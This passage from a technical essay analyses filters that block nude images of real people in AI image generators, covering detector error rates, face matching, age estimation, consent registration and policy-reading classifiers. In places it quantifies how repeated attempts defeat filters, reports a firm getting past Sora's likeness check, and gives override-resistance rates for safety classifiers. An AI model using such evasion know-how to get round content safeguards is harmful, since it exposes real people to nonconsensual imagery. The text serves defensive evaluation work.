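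The ban thus multiplies the number of tries by about five. If each picture takes ten seconds to make, eleven tries take less than two minutes and fifty-nine take about ten minutes, so neither filter is much of an obstacle to a determined user with unlimited attempts.

Real tries are not independent, however. A filter with fixed settings returns the same result every time it checks the same picture. Even when the generator draws a new picture, the woman's face, the user's request and whatever made B succeed or fail may stay the same.

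Fanshawe and colleagues illustrate this with a stool test for bowel cancer that over a thousand patients took twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. The second missed the same patient, so the two tests together still detected only 90%. If the results of repeat tests were independent, the chance of detecting a given cancer at least once in two tests would be 99%. Ten cancers is a small sample, but this is what we would expect if something about the patient caused the miss.

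Suppose the filter in the worked example has a joint recall of 95% for half of the people whom users target and 57% for the other half, whom it recognizes less well. The average recall is still 76%, but the average chance of at least one miss in eleven tries is about 71%, compared with 95% when everyone is equally easy to recognize. A miss within eleven tries is almost certain for people in the badly recognized half and has a chance of about 43% for the others.

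Users also learn from refusals, so someone who changes the request after each one may find a weak point in the filter sooner than someone who tries requests at random.

Account limits change the calculation by capping n. If a service suspends an account at its third blocked request, a user who asks only for violations gets one through unless the filter catches the first three. The chance of success is 1 − 0.76³, or about 56%, under the joint rule, and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, under the ban. Suspension helps only if opening another account is difficult.

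The same limit would punish innocent users. If the false alarm rate is 4.75% and errors are independent, someone who makes 100 permitted nude pictures of fictional adults has about an 86% chance of at least three wrongful blocks. A provider that wants to suspend people for repeated violations therefore needs a much more precise filter, or a person to review the blocked pictures first.

### Two correct detections and a wrong verdict

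Suppose a tourist asks for a picture of herself, fully dressed, beside Michelangelo's *David*. Detector A correctly finds a nude figure and detector B correctly finds a real person, so the joint rule blocks the picture. But the picture doesn't break a rule against nude pictures of real people, because the only nude figure is the statue.

The rule requires both attributes to belong to the same figure. In symbols, with ∃ meaning "there is", it forbids a picture if

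∃x (nude(x) ∧ real(x))

whereas two detectors that each examine the whole picture test for

(∃x nude(x)) ∧ (∃y real(y))

Every picture that meets the first condition also meets the second, so with perfect detectors this mismatch causes false alarms but no misses. Better detectors cannot remove those false alarms, since neither detector has made an error. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a failure so that the picture must also be unsafe.

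One remedy is to crop each person out of the picture and run both detectors on each crop. Gutfeter and colleagues tested this approach with only one detector, a classifier for sexually explicit content that examines each detected person's silhouette. They found its results easier to interpret than those of a classifier that examined the whole image, but no more accurate, and concluded that it could not serve as the final classifier on its own.

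Examining people one by one also adds a step that can fail. If the person detector found 95% of the figures in the worked example, and its errors were independent of the other detectors' errors, the joint recall would fall from 76% to about 72%. When people embrace, their regions can overlap, so one person's face and another's body end up in the same cutout. The evidence for a real identity may also not be in the picture. If B relies on names in the request, it may flag the name of a painter whose style the user wants for a nude of an invented model.

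Whether the attributes must belong to the same person depends on the rule. The Polish hotline that supplied Gutfeter and colleagues with data has a category of abuse material for sexual acts in the presence of a minor. A filter that required the child and the sexual content to be in the same silhouette could miss violations of this kind that two whole-image detectors would catch.

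## How can a system tell that the person shown is real, adult and consenting?

The worked example above used a hypothetical detector B that recognizes real people with 80% recall. A picture alone does not show whether the person in it exists, so such a detector also needs a name in the request, an uploaded photograph, or a match with a face already on file.

### Names and uploaded photographs

A prompt filter can refuse or alter any request that names a public figure on its list. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), which covers the first release of the company's video generator, describes lists of blocked words and a language model that rewrote users' requests, removing the names of public figures. A user who asked for a famous senator would then get a video of a generic politician.

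Such lists don't cover private individuals. A list long enough to include them would block most names in fiction, since invented characters share their names with living people. A model also usually can't draw a private person from a name alone. Creţu and colleagues used three child actors as stand-ins for ordinary children. The actors had become famous too late to appear in the models' training data, and the researchers confirmed that the models could not draw them by name. A user who wants a picture of a classmate or a former partner therefore usually has to supply a photograph, and the request may not contain a name.

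This makes the upload itself useful evidence. A service can treat every photorealistic person in an uploaded picture as real, without identifying them. OpenAI first let only some users upload pictures of people to Sora. When it launched the next version in September 2025, it restricted all uploads showing a photorealistic person, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). The rule wrongly covers invented faces from other image generators, and it misses real people the user describes in words. But it covers private individuals, whom name lists miss, and its false alarms affect only people who upload pictures of faces.

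OpenAI also tested Sora 2's filters on thousands of prompts from people trying to defeat them. The filters blocked 98.40% of violating sexual content that used a person's likeness, and wrongly blocked 2.40% of harmless content in the same category. Without a likeness, the figures were 96.04% and 3.80%. The filters blocked sexual material whether or not it showed a real person, so they did not have to distinguish real people from invented ones. The first pair of figures is therefore not a recall and false alarm rate for detecting nudity combined with a real identity.

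### Matching faces

Face recognition can identify a particular person. A neural network converts each face into a list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person produce similar lists. The system reports a match when the distance between two lists is below a threshold. A service can compare a generated face with one photograph, such as the user's upload, or with a database of many people's faces.

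Chance resemblance causes false matches. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying rare diseases that affect the face, tests whether synthetic faces resemble the real patients whose pictures trained the generator. It sets the threshold so that 1% of other real photographs would wrongly match someone in the training data. At that threshold, about 8 of 4,746 synthetic faces (0.17%) matched. Some of the eight may be partial copies of patients rather than chance resemblances, but either way a generated face can match a person whom nobody asked the generator to draw.

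False matches multiply with the size of the database. If each comparison has a probability p of producing a false match, the formula for repeated independent attempts also gives the chance that an invented face matches at least one of N people:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose p, the chance of a false match in a single comparison, is one in a million. Comparing a face with one uploaded photograph will almost never produce a false match. With a database of 100,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is about 10%, and with a million people it is 63%. A database that included most private individuals would match nearly every invented face to somebody, unless the provider set a much stricter threshold and accepted missing more true matches.

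Privacy law also limits whose faces a database can include. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation forbids using biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry. A provider that wanted to check every generated nude against the general population would need permission from people who have never used its service.

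The databases that do exist consist mostly of volunteers. YouTube's likeness detection tool searches newly uploaded videos for the faces of people who have enrolled. Enrollees must be over 18, run or manage a channel, and submit a government ID and a short video of their face. To find them, the tool has to scan every face in a video, including children's. YouTube says it immediately discards the data on anyone who has not enrolled. It relies on consent for enrolled people and on its "legitimate interests" for everyone else. The tool is unavailable in some countries. YouTube extended eligibility to all adult creators in 2026, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. TikTok was testing a similar tool by July, according to *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (Priyadarshini, 2026).

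Enrollment limits recall. If 2% of the people users target have enrolled, even a perfect matcher will catch at most 2% of the violations. A match is good evidence that the person is real, but the lack of a match is almost no evidence that she is invented.

### Age

A real person's birth date determines whether they are an adult, but an invented person has only an apparent age and perhaps an age the user asked for. Most tests of age detection concern real people.

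Creţu and colleagues ran the child detectors mentioned above on two collections of captioned pictures scraped from the web. On the first, the method with 93.9% recall and a 35.0% false alarm rate missed about 100 of the 1,675 pictures with children and wrongly flagged about 2,900 of the 8,262 without. Some false alarms came from crude keyword matching, which can flag a caption containing "celebration" because the word contains "brat". On the second collection, the best method combined Amazon's commercial face-analysis service with a language model that read the captions. It found 92.4% of the pictures with children and wrongly flagged 13.3% of those without.

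These rates come from web pictures and could be better or worse on the outputs of a deployed image generator. The task was harder than a typical age test because Creţu and colleagues also counted drawings and partial views of children, but captions made it easier. An image generator has the user's request instead of a caption, and someone trying to evade the rule has no reason to mention a child.

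OpenAI published better results for a classifier it used in the first version of Sora. The classifier was supposed to flag realistic children but allow non-sexual cartoons and sketches of children.

| Test pictures | Number | Flagged as a realistic child | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic children | 1,589 | 1,555 | 97.9% |
| Realistic adults | 1,370 | 36 | 2.6% |
| Fictional children | 1,050 | 323 | 30.8% |
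| Fictional adults | 965 | 7 | 0.7% |

(The shares follow from the counts. OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracy figures for the two groups of adults.)

The rule itself combines two attributes, childhood and realism, and the classifier did worst on pictures with only one of them. Of its 366 false alarms, 323 were pictures of fictional children. Its precision was 81% on a test set in which almost a third of the pictures showed realistic children. If only 1 in 100 realistic pictures showed a child, and the error rates stayed the same, precision on realistic pictures would be about 27%.

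OpenAI did not break the results down by age, although a five-year-old is much easier to classify than a seventeen-year-old. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites earlier research that found accuracy falls sharply in adolescence, where legal age limits lie. Researchers who study underage detection therefore measure how often a system places someone on the wrong side of the age limit, as well as its average error in years.

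Average errors still help in judging how fine a distinction is possible. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports continuing tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology on millions of official photographs. For people aged 18 to 24, the better algorithms are wrong by about two or three years on average. The error depends heavily on the type of photograph. One algorithm was off by 2.8 years on police mugshots and by 10.5 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varies with sex and region of birth, so a fixed threshold would wrongly block adults from some groups more often than others.

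An algorithm with an average error of two years cannot reliably tell 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds, but its results can still look excellent if most of the people tested are much younger or older than the age limit. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems* (Athar, Koner and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on photographs from India's national identity program. The system's average error was 2.94 years, but with the threshold set to accept 1% of false claims to be 18 or older, it rejected only 0.4% of true claims. Standardized photographs probably helped, as did the many people whose ages were far from 18.

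Shops that sell alcohol deal with this uncertainty by asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. The best algorithm for this purpose wrongly passed 1.7% of minors in the institute's May results, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. An invented woman who looks 22 has no identification to show, so for an image generator the same safety margin amounts to a ban on nude pictures of anyone who looks younger than 25.

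Age is also hard to judge from generated faces. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined faces that eight text-to-image models produced from explicit instructions about age. Faces meant to show teenagers (10 to 19) were often visually indistinguishable from those meant to show young adults (20 to 39). The paper attributes the resulting classification errors mainly to the pictures, not the classifier. A better age estimator would not solve this, because two faces that look the same age should get the same estimate.

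The service has to decide whether to go by the requested age or the apparent age. If it uses only the requested age, a user can ask for an adult and receive a picture that looks like a child. Apparent age is the safer choice for invented people, although it blocks some pictures that users meant to show adults. It works less well for photographs of real people, because the law goes by birth date and protects a seventeen-year-old who looks 22.

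Age estimation has one practical advantage over face matching because it needs no database of known people. *Position* (2026) argues that age estimators do not process biometric data, and tests whether they can match two photographs of the same person. If regulators accept the argument, a provider could check apparent age in every picture without the consent that face matching may require.

### Registering consent

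Evidence of consent has to come from outside the picture. Consent can be limited to certain uses or withdrawn later. A system can record it by letting people register their own likeness and decide who may use it.

When OpenAI launched Sora 2, the service was supposed to block videos of real people unless they had opted in through a feature called cameo, later renamed characters. To opt in, a person recorded their face and voice and chose which users could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says that the person could revoke access at any time, and could see and delete any video that used their likeness, including other people's drafts. They could also turn on stricter limits, for example against embarrassing situations or major changes to their appearance.

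By March 2026, OpenAI also let users upload photographs of family and friends after stating that the people shown had consented, which is a weaker form of proof. Almost everyone who has consent will make this statement, but so will most people determined to proceed without it. The likelihood ratio described above is therefore close to one, and the statement provides little evidence of consent. It may deter some users, and it gives the provider grounds to punish those who lie. OpenAI applied stricter rules to videos made from these photographs than to those made with registered characters, which makes sense given the weaker evidence.

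The system no longer operates. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026, and scheduled the end of developers' access for September 24, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. In October, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI planned to bring it back.

Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* describes a narrower system, in which an adult account holder records their own face and voice and can then appear in generated videos. Google extended this in July to Vids, its video editor, according to *Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar* (2026). PPC Land's *Google Vids gains Gemini Omni editing and avatars for paid users only* notes that the avatar is limited to the account holder's own likeness. The service therefore doesn't have to manage permission between users and only has to establish that the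 person at the camera is the person in the video. According to the Gemini help page, avatars in Gemini are not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Deleting an avatar only partly withdraws consent, because it prevents new videos but leaves published ones in place.

Both systems depend on the identity check at registration. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, told TIME that it used public footage of executives and entertainers to get past Sora's check within 24 hours, and that it succeeded with every likeness it tried. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system for the purpose, but Reality Defender's chief executive said that a bright tenth-grader could do the same. The company has a commercial interest in the result, but a perfect success rate is hard to dismiss. A false registration can also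 do more damage than no registration, because the service then has a record that the victim agreed.

### Refuse first, or wait for a complaint?

Like X and Meta, the provider of an image generator needs a default for cases where consent is unknown. It can refuse the picture until someone proves consent, or allow it until someone complains.

Suppose 1,000 users each upload a photograph of a different adult and ask for a nude version, and 100 of those adults have consented. Forty of the 100 have registered their consent, and the identity check makes no errors. If the service refuses every request without registered consent, it makes 40 pictures and wrongly refuses 60. If it permits requests by default, it makes all 1,000, including 900 of people who did not consent. If one in ten of those 900 people discovers the picture and reports it successfully, the service removes 90 pictures and 810 remain.

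If the system wrongly refuses a request, the mistake affects users with an honest purpose and people who would have agreed but never registered. They know about the refusal and can often fix it by registering. If the system wrongly permits a request, the mistake affects the person shown, who may not know that the picture exists.

A simple calculation gives the point at which refusal becomes the better default. Let p be the probability that the person has not consented, h the harm of a violation, and b the loss from refusing a permitted picture. Refusal does less expected harm when

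p × h > (1 − p) × b

Even if nine in ten people had consented, refusal would be better as long as a violation was more than nine times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A violation involving a nude picture seems to exceed that ratio easily. The harm from an ordinary clothed portrait is usually much smaller, so a service that refuses nude pictures by default can still reasonably permit clothed portraits and respond to complaints.

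Complaint procedures also vary in how much they require of the victim. Google has a form for people whose likeness someone has generated with its Gemini app without their consent. The complainant must be at least 18, sign in to a personal Google account, pass a selfie check, and upload a copy of the picture or video. The form rejects any file that Google's system does not recognize as output from Google's AI. If the complaint succeeds, Google may restrict the account that made the picture, but the victim must request removal through a separate procedure. xAI accepts reports about Grok from people without an account and treats them as removal requests.

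People with representatives are better placed to complain than, for example, a student whose classmate has made a picture of her, because she has no estate or union to notice it. Sora's opt-in rule did not prevent videos of dead public figures such as Martin Luther King Jr., who could not register or object. NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI acted only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union.

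Likeness detection reduces this disadvantage by notifying enrolled people, but YouTube does not promise to remove what they report. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that creators had asked it to remove relatively few videos. YouTube allows parody and satire, which matters for politicians because they would rarely consent to being mocked. This is a good reason not to require permission for every use of a face, but a much weaker reason not to require it for sexual images.

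By November 2026, YouTube's tool could also block matching videos, according to *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026). Blocking brings enrolled people closer to refusal by default, but it makes false matches more harmful, because the tool also finds genuine footage, according to YouTube's help page. *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses* (McConvey, 2026) describes a plan to restrict nonconsensual deepfakes by law. The law would not depend on enrollment, but people whose rights are violated would still have to find out that the picture exists.

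## Can one classifier judge the combination as a whole?

A joint classifier examines the whole request or picture and gives one verdict, instead of scoring each attribute separately. It can learn how the parts relate. For example, it could learn from labeled pictures that the nude figure beside the clothed tourist is Michelangelo's *David* and not a person. It cannot supply missing facts about identity or consent.

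Some combinations cannot be judged by scoring their parts separately. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of memes, which are pictures with a caption. "Love the way you smell today" is a friendly caption, but over a picture of a skunk it becomes an insult. So does "look how many people love you" over a tumbleweed in an empty landscape. Swapping the two captions makes the memes odd but not insulting.

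Suppose a filter gives each picture a score a and each caption a score b, and blocks a meme when the sum exceeds a threshold t. To block the two insults, it needs

a(skunk) + b(smell) > t

a(tumbleweed) + b(love) > t

and to permit the two odd memes, it needs

a(skunk) + b(love) ≤ t

a(tumbleweed) + b(smell) ≤ t

The first two sums add up to more than 2t, and the last two add up to at most 2t. Both totals contain the same four scores, so no choice of scores can work. Requiring a picture detector and a caption detector to both trigger fails too, because any picture and caption that trigger their detectors in the insults also trigger them in the odd memes.

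Nudity combined with a real identity is a simpler case because the same two attributes matter every time. If a picture shows only one person, separate scores for the two attributes can express the rule. A joint classifier therefore adds less here than it does for hateful memes or underage drinking, where the meaning depends on which things appear together and how.

### Harmless look-alikes

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether classifiers judge picture and caption together. For each hateful meme, annotators tried to find a minimal change that made it harmless, replacing only the picture or only the caption. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses, or change the caption to a plain remark about how skunks smell. A classifier that had learned to flag all skunks or all compliments would wrongly flag one of these harmless versions.

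Half of the test memes were hateful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture only (better of two models) | 52.7% |
| Caption only | 62.8% |
| Average of the picture and caption scores | 63.2% |
| Best joint model | 69.5% |
| Trained human annotators | 84.7% |

Averaging the two scores was barely better than the caption alone, while the best joint model scored about six points higher. But the look-alikes left some clues in the captions. One test meme in ten was hateful because of one part alone, nearly always the caption. Hateful combinations made up 40% of the test, but look-alikes with the same caption and a new picture made up only 20%. If each look-alike had its own hateful original, a perfect caption-only rule could still have reached 80%.

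Joint models now score roughly as well as the annotators. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached 83.5% with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small open-weight model that takes images and text. Without special training, the same model scored 63.4%, no better than averaging two separate scores did in 2020. They trained it first on background knowledge needed to understand the memes, such as historical events, then on yes-or-no labels, and finally on the memes for which its predictions were least certain. Training on labels alone raised the score to 75.6%, while training it to write an explanation together with the label raised it only to 72.0%.

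Model size helped less than training for the task. A method built on a model ten times as large, but not trained for this task, reached 75.8%. General-purpose models did about as well on a different set of 354 memes. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was right 78.8% of the time (*Small Cues, Big Consequences*, 2026). Anthropic has since released stronger models.

A high score is evidence of joint judgment only if the test rules out shortcuts, and many newer tests do not. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited five public tests in which safety is supposed to depend on both a picture and a request. All five had a shortcut. In one, simple color statistics alone could separate the safe pictures from the unsafe ones. Pairing a harmless and a harmful request with the same photograph removed that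 shortcut, but then a classifier could rely on the request alone. With a gray rectangle in place of the photograph, it still scored 0.96, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues built a test that combined safe and hazardous scenes with requests to describe something or to act. Asking how to serve a dish, for example, is harmful only if the food is spoiled. Each group of these combinations had one unsafe case, and no rule based on only the picture or only the request could rank it first in more than half of the groups. A simple classifier that read the internal state of a model given both parts ranked the unsafe case first in 95.8% of groups. A classifier that received separate encodings of the picture and the request, side by side, did nearly as well, at 93.0%. This fits the argument above, because a case is unsafe when the scene is hazardous and the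 request is to act, so a classifier can add up the evidence from the two parts.

Such classifiers did not transfer well. Their scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.67 when they were trained on one public test and tried on another.

### What existing filters catch

Zhang and colleagues tested eight filters on TwoHamsters, their set of paired items that are harmless separately but harmful together. All the unsafe pictures came from FLUX.1. They report recall and precision but not false alarm rates, which can be calculated from the other figures.

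The test set had 5,851 unsafe prompts and, it appears, 500 safe ones. The accuracy of Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter is consistent with this ratio. The filter caught no violations, yet its accuracy was 7.88%, almost exactly the share of safe items in such a set (500 of 6,351). The best filter, an ensemble of two others, had a recall of 92.10% and a precision of 96.82%. It therefore caught about 5,389 violations and blocked about 5,566 items in total. The other 177 blocked items were safe, which gives a false alarm rate of about 35% on the 500 safe items.

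The same calculation works for the other filters. The last column shows what precision would be if 1% of traffic were violations and the error rates stayed the same.

| Filter | What it examines | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision at 1% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion filter | Picture | 0% | 0% | none caught |
| MultiHeaded | Picture | 21.46% | 0.6% | 27% |
| PerspectiveVision | Picture | 24.74% | 1.2% | 17% |
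| LLaVA-Guard | Picture | 46.86% | 1.0% | 32% |
| Q16 | Picture | 52.93% | 1.2% | 31% |
| NSFW-T | Prompt | 83.07% | 35% | 2% |
| NSFW-T and Q16 together | Both | 92.10% | 35% | 3% |

(The eighth filter, a detector of explicit pictures, caught 0.60% of violations and had no false alarms.)

The ensemble looks much worse in ordinary traffic. If 1,000 of 100,000 requests were violations, it would catch 921 and also block about 35,000 permitted requests. LLaVA-Guard and Q16 would catch only about half of the violations, but about a third of the requests they block would be violations. Their false alarm rates are estimated from only five or six mistakes each, so the true rates could easily be half or twice as high, though still clearly far below the ensemble's 35%.

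Because the lopsided test set inflates precision, Zhang and colleagues recommend recall and the F1 score instead. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test set inflates F1 too. A filter that blocked every picture would have 100% recall and 92.1% precision, giving it an F1 score of 95.9%, higher than the ensemble's 94.4%. Its accuracy would also be higher, at 92.1% against 89.9%.

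The ensemble catches about as many violations as it would if its two filters made independent errors. NSFW-T misses 16.93% of violations and Q16 misses 47.07%, so both would miss about 8% by chance, and the ensemble missed 7.9%. Nearly all its false alarms come from NSFW-T, which examines only the words of the prompt. That filter may have detected the style of the harmful prompts, since Zhang and colleagues had told a language model to write them so that the two concepts would express a particular harm.

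The Stable Diffusion filter's 0% result is less bad than it seems, because the filter checks for explicit content and none of the pairs includes nudity.

### Training on the combinations

The obvious remedy is to train filters on harmful combinations. Zhang and colleagues did this with MultiHeaded and PerspectiveVision, two of the weaker picture filters. In one version, they split the examples at random, so the same pairs of concepts appeared in training and testing. In the other, they trained on half the pairs and tested on the rest.

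| Recall | Before training | Familiar pairs | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHeaded | 21.46% | 90.56% | 68.26% |
| PerspectiveVision | 24.74% | 84.87% | 69.89% |

About two-thirds of MultiHeaded's improvement and three-quarters of PerspectiveVision's carried over to unseen pairs, so the filters did more than memorize the familiar ones. But both missed more violations on unseen pairs than on familiar ones. The miss rate rose from 9% to 32% for MultiHeaded and from 15% to 30% for PerspectiveVision.

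MultiHeaded's precision is less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues report an F1 score of 77.49% on familiar pairs and 57.65% on unseen ones. Together with its recall, these scores imply a precision of about 68% and 50%, so about half the pictures it blocked on unseen pairs were safe. The original filter's precision was 99.76%, but the two filters can't be compared fairly on precision because the later test must have had a larger share of safe pictures. The original test had almost twelve unsafe pictures for each safe one, so a filter with 90.56% recall would have had a precision of at least 91% even if it had blocked every safe picture.

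The unseen pairs were also partly familiar, because many of the 51 pairs share a concept. Five include a Black person, for example, and four include a wine bottle. A filter could catch an unseen pair by learning that pictures of Black people are often violations in this data. This would raise recall, but the filter would be discriminatory and cause many false alarms. Kiela and colleagues added look-alikes partly to prevent such shortcuts, since a classifier might otherwise learn that the word "black" signals hate speech. Training on many harmless pictures of Black people should help, but a fair test would hold out whole concepts as well as pairs, and report false alarms on each concept alone.

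The results suggest that training on examples works reasonably well for combinations a provider can list in advance. New combinations are harder, and they can appear overnight when a news event or a joke turns two ordinary things into an insult.

### A classifier that reads the rule

A filter trained on examples infers the rule from what the labeled violations have in common, and the provider has to retrain it when the rule changes. A policy-reading classifier is a language model that receives the written policy along with each item and reasons about whether the item breaks it.

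In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models that anyone can download and modify (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). Each model takes a policy written by the developer and the content to judge, such as a user's request or a whole conversation, and returns a verdict with the reasoning that led to it. The developer can read the reasoning, find where the policy was unclear, and rewrite the policy without retraining the model. OpenAI trained its original internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts.

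A short combination rule might look like this:

> **Intimate images of real people.** "Nude" means that the picture shows a person's genitals, anus or female nipples. Treat a person as real if the request names an actual individual or if the user uploaded a photorealistic picture of them. "Consent" means a consent record that the service has attached to this request. A statement by the user is not consent. **Block** the request if any one person in the picture is nude AND real AND has NOT consented. **Always block** sexual or nude pictures of anyone who is, or looks, under 18. **Allow** nude pictures of invented adults, clothed pictures of real adults, and pictures of a clothed real adult beside a nude statue or painting. Answer "block" or "allow", and name the sentence that decided the case.

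The words "any one person" mean that all the attributes must belong to the same figure. The permitted examples show what falls just outside the rule, as the harmless look-alikes do for memes. When facts are missing, the rule treats an uploaded face as real and assumes there is no consent without a record. The service still has to attach the consent record.

The gpt-oss-safeguard models also accept only text, so they can't examine pictures. They could apply this rule to a written request or to another model's description of a picture, but any mistakes in the description would carry over into their judgments.

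OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well the models apply several policies at once. An answer counts as correct only if the model gives the right label under every policy.

| Model | Accuracy under several policies |
|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
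| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the special training) | 32.5% |

These figures look worse than they are, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If errors were independent, an overall accuracy of 46.3% would correspond to about 86% on each of five policies, or about 93% on each of ten. OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or separate rates for missed violations and false alarms, so the results can't show how well the models would enforce a particular combination rule.

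OpenAI states two limits of models that reason from a written policy. A classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labeled examples can still outperform them, especially for complex risks. Reasoning also takes time and computing power, so it is hard to apply to everything on a large platform. But a provider cannot freely collect examples of nonconsensual intimate imagery to train a classifier, so a model that reasons from a written policy may be the best option there, even if it is less accurate than an ideal trained classifier would be.

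The written request can also contain instructions aimed at the classifier. In a chat test where user messages tried to override the system's instructions, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted 72.8% of the time and the smaller one 51.2%. OpenAI does not recommend using the models for chat, and the test did not involve classifying content, but a provider should check for the same weakness before relying on them as filters.

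### A fast filter and a slow reviewer

OpenAI limits the computing power needed by reviewing content in two stages. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier with high recall picks out anything related to the subject. Safety Reasoner then examines only that content and decides how the system should respond. For image generation and Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step as the system produces them and can block unsafe ones in real time. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power in some launches.

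Suppose a service uses two stages to enforce the rule about nude pictures. In this invented example, it receives a million requests, of which 100,000 are for nudity, and 1,000 of those violate the rule. The fast filter flags 99% of requests for nudity and 5% of the others, so 144,000 requests go to the slow reviewer. The reviewer catches 90% of the violations it examines, wrongly blocks 2% of the permitted requests for nudity, and makes no mistakes on requests for clothed pictures.

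| | Requests reviewed slowly | Violations caught | Permitted requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reviewer alone | 1,000,000 | 900 | 1,980 |
| Fast filter, then slow reviewer | 144,000 | 891 | 1,960 |

The fast filter eliminates 86% of the slow reviews but lets nine more violations through. Precision is about 31% with or without it. The filter hardly reduces false alarms because it selects by subject, so it sends on almost every permitted nude, and only the slow reviewer can distinguish these from violations. A first stage that judged the combination itself could also reduce false alarms, but only if its mistakes differed from the slow reviewer's.

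The service can also let a picture through while the slow reviewer is still working and intervene later. OpenAI sometimes does this to avoid delays. This works poorly for intimate imagery, because the user may save the picture before the service intervenes.

### Policy-reading classifiers for pictures

Several classifiers released in 2026 read a policy and examine a picture directly, but it is hard to get them to change their verdict when the policy changes. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that filters trained under one policy tended to keep applying it when given another, and sometimes lost the ability to follow instructions at all. Its test, SafeEditBench, uses pairs of pictures that are nearly identical because only the harmful part was edited out, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. People labeled the pairs under five policies,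 from one that permits almost everything to one that forbids kissing.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, built a larger test with 265 pictures and 2,000 questions. Almost every picture is paired with some policies that permit it and others that forbid it. Besides accuracy, they measure how often a classifier judges the same picture correctly under both a policy that permits it and one that forbids it. A classifier that ignores the policy and always gives the same verdict on a picture scores zero, and one that guesses at random between the two verdicts scores 25%.

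| Classifier | Accuracy | Both sides right | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% | 0.28 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% | 1.07 s |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% | 1.04 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% | 5.96 s |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% | 0.16 s |
| People | 89.0% | not reported | not reported |

Llama Guard 4, Meta's specialized safety filter, almost never changed its verdict correctly. The three general models in the table are no longer their companies' latest, and newer ones may do better. Song and colleagues trained their own classifier, PolicyShiftGuard, on pairs of cases with the same picture, one under a policy that permits it and one under a policy that forbids it. These pairs use the same idea as the harmless look-alikes, except that the policy changes instead of the picture. PolicyShiftGuard's average F1 score fell from 76.9%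 to 59.2% without the part of the training that compared the two cases directly.

PolicyShiftGuard was still more accurate on the kinds of policy it had trained on (86.3%) than on new ones (69.9%), where Gemini 3 Flash scored 78.3%. A filter by Piao and colleagues, also trained to follow changing policies, got both sides right only 4.0% of the time on Song and colleagues' test. As with unseen pairs of concepts, training a filter to follow changes in one set of rules did not guarantee that it would follow changes in another.

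A version of PolicyShiftGuard trained to reason before answering had an average F1 score 12.3 points lower than the version that answered immediately. Xu and colleagues similarly found that training a model to explain and judge memes at the same time made it less accurate. But reasoning helped Qwen3.5-35B, which had not been trained for the task, get both sides right 29.8% of the time instead of 18.6%, though it took 13 seconds per picture instead of 0.12. So reasoning may be worth the extra time mainly when a provider has no examples to train on.

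Many of Song and colleagues' policies are, in a sense, combination rules. One forbids exposed genitals unless the picture is medical or educational, and another makes an exception for art. But none of the ten attributes in their nudity category records whether the person is real or has consented. Privacy is a separate category, and the test forbids a picture if it breaks the rule in any one category. The test therefore can't express a rule that permits nudity and permits real people but forbids nude pictures of real people.

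## Can the combination be removed from the model itself?

A filter tries to block the request or the result, but the model can still draw the forbidden picture. A provider can also try to remove that ability. Concept erasure changes a trained model's weights, or steers its generation, so that it no longer produces a chosen concept. Training-data filtering removes pictures of a concept before training so that the model does not learn it. Researchers developed both methods mainly for single concepts such as nudity. Enforcing a combination rule requires more, because the model must stop drawing the combination but still be able to draw each part.

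### Pushing the combination away and holding its parts

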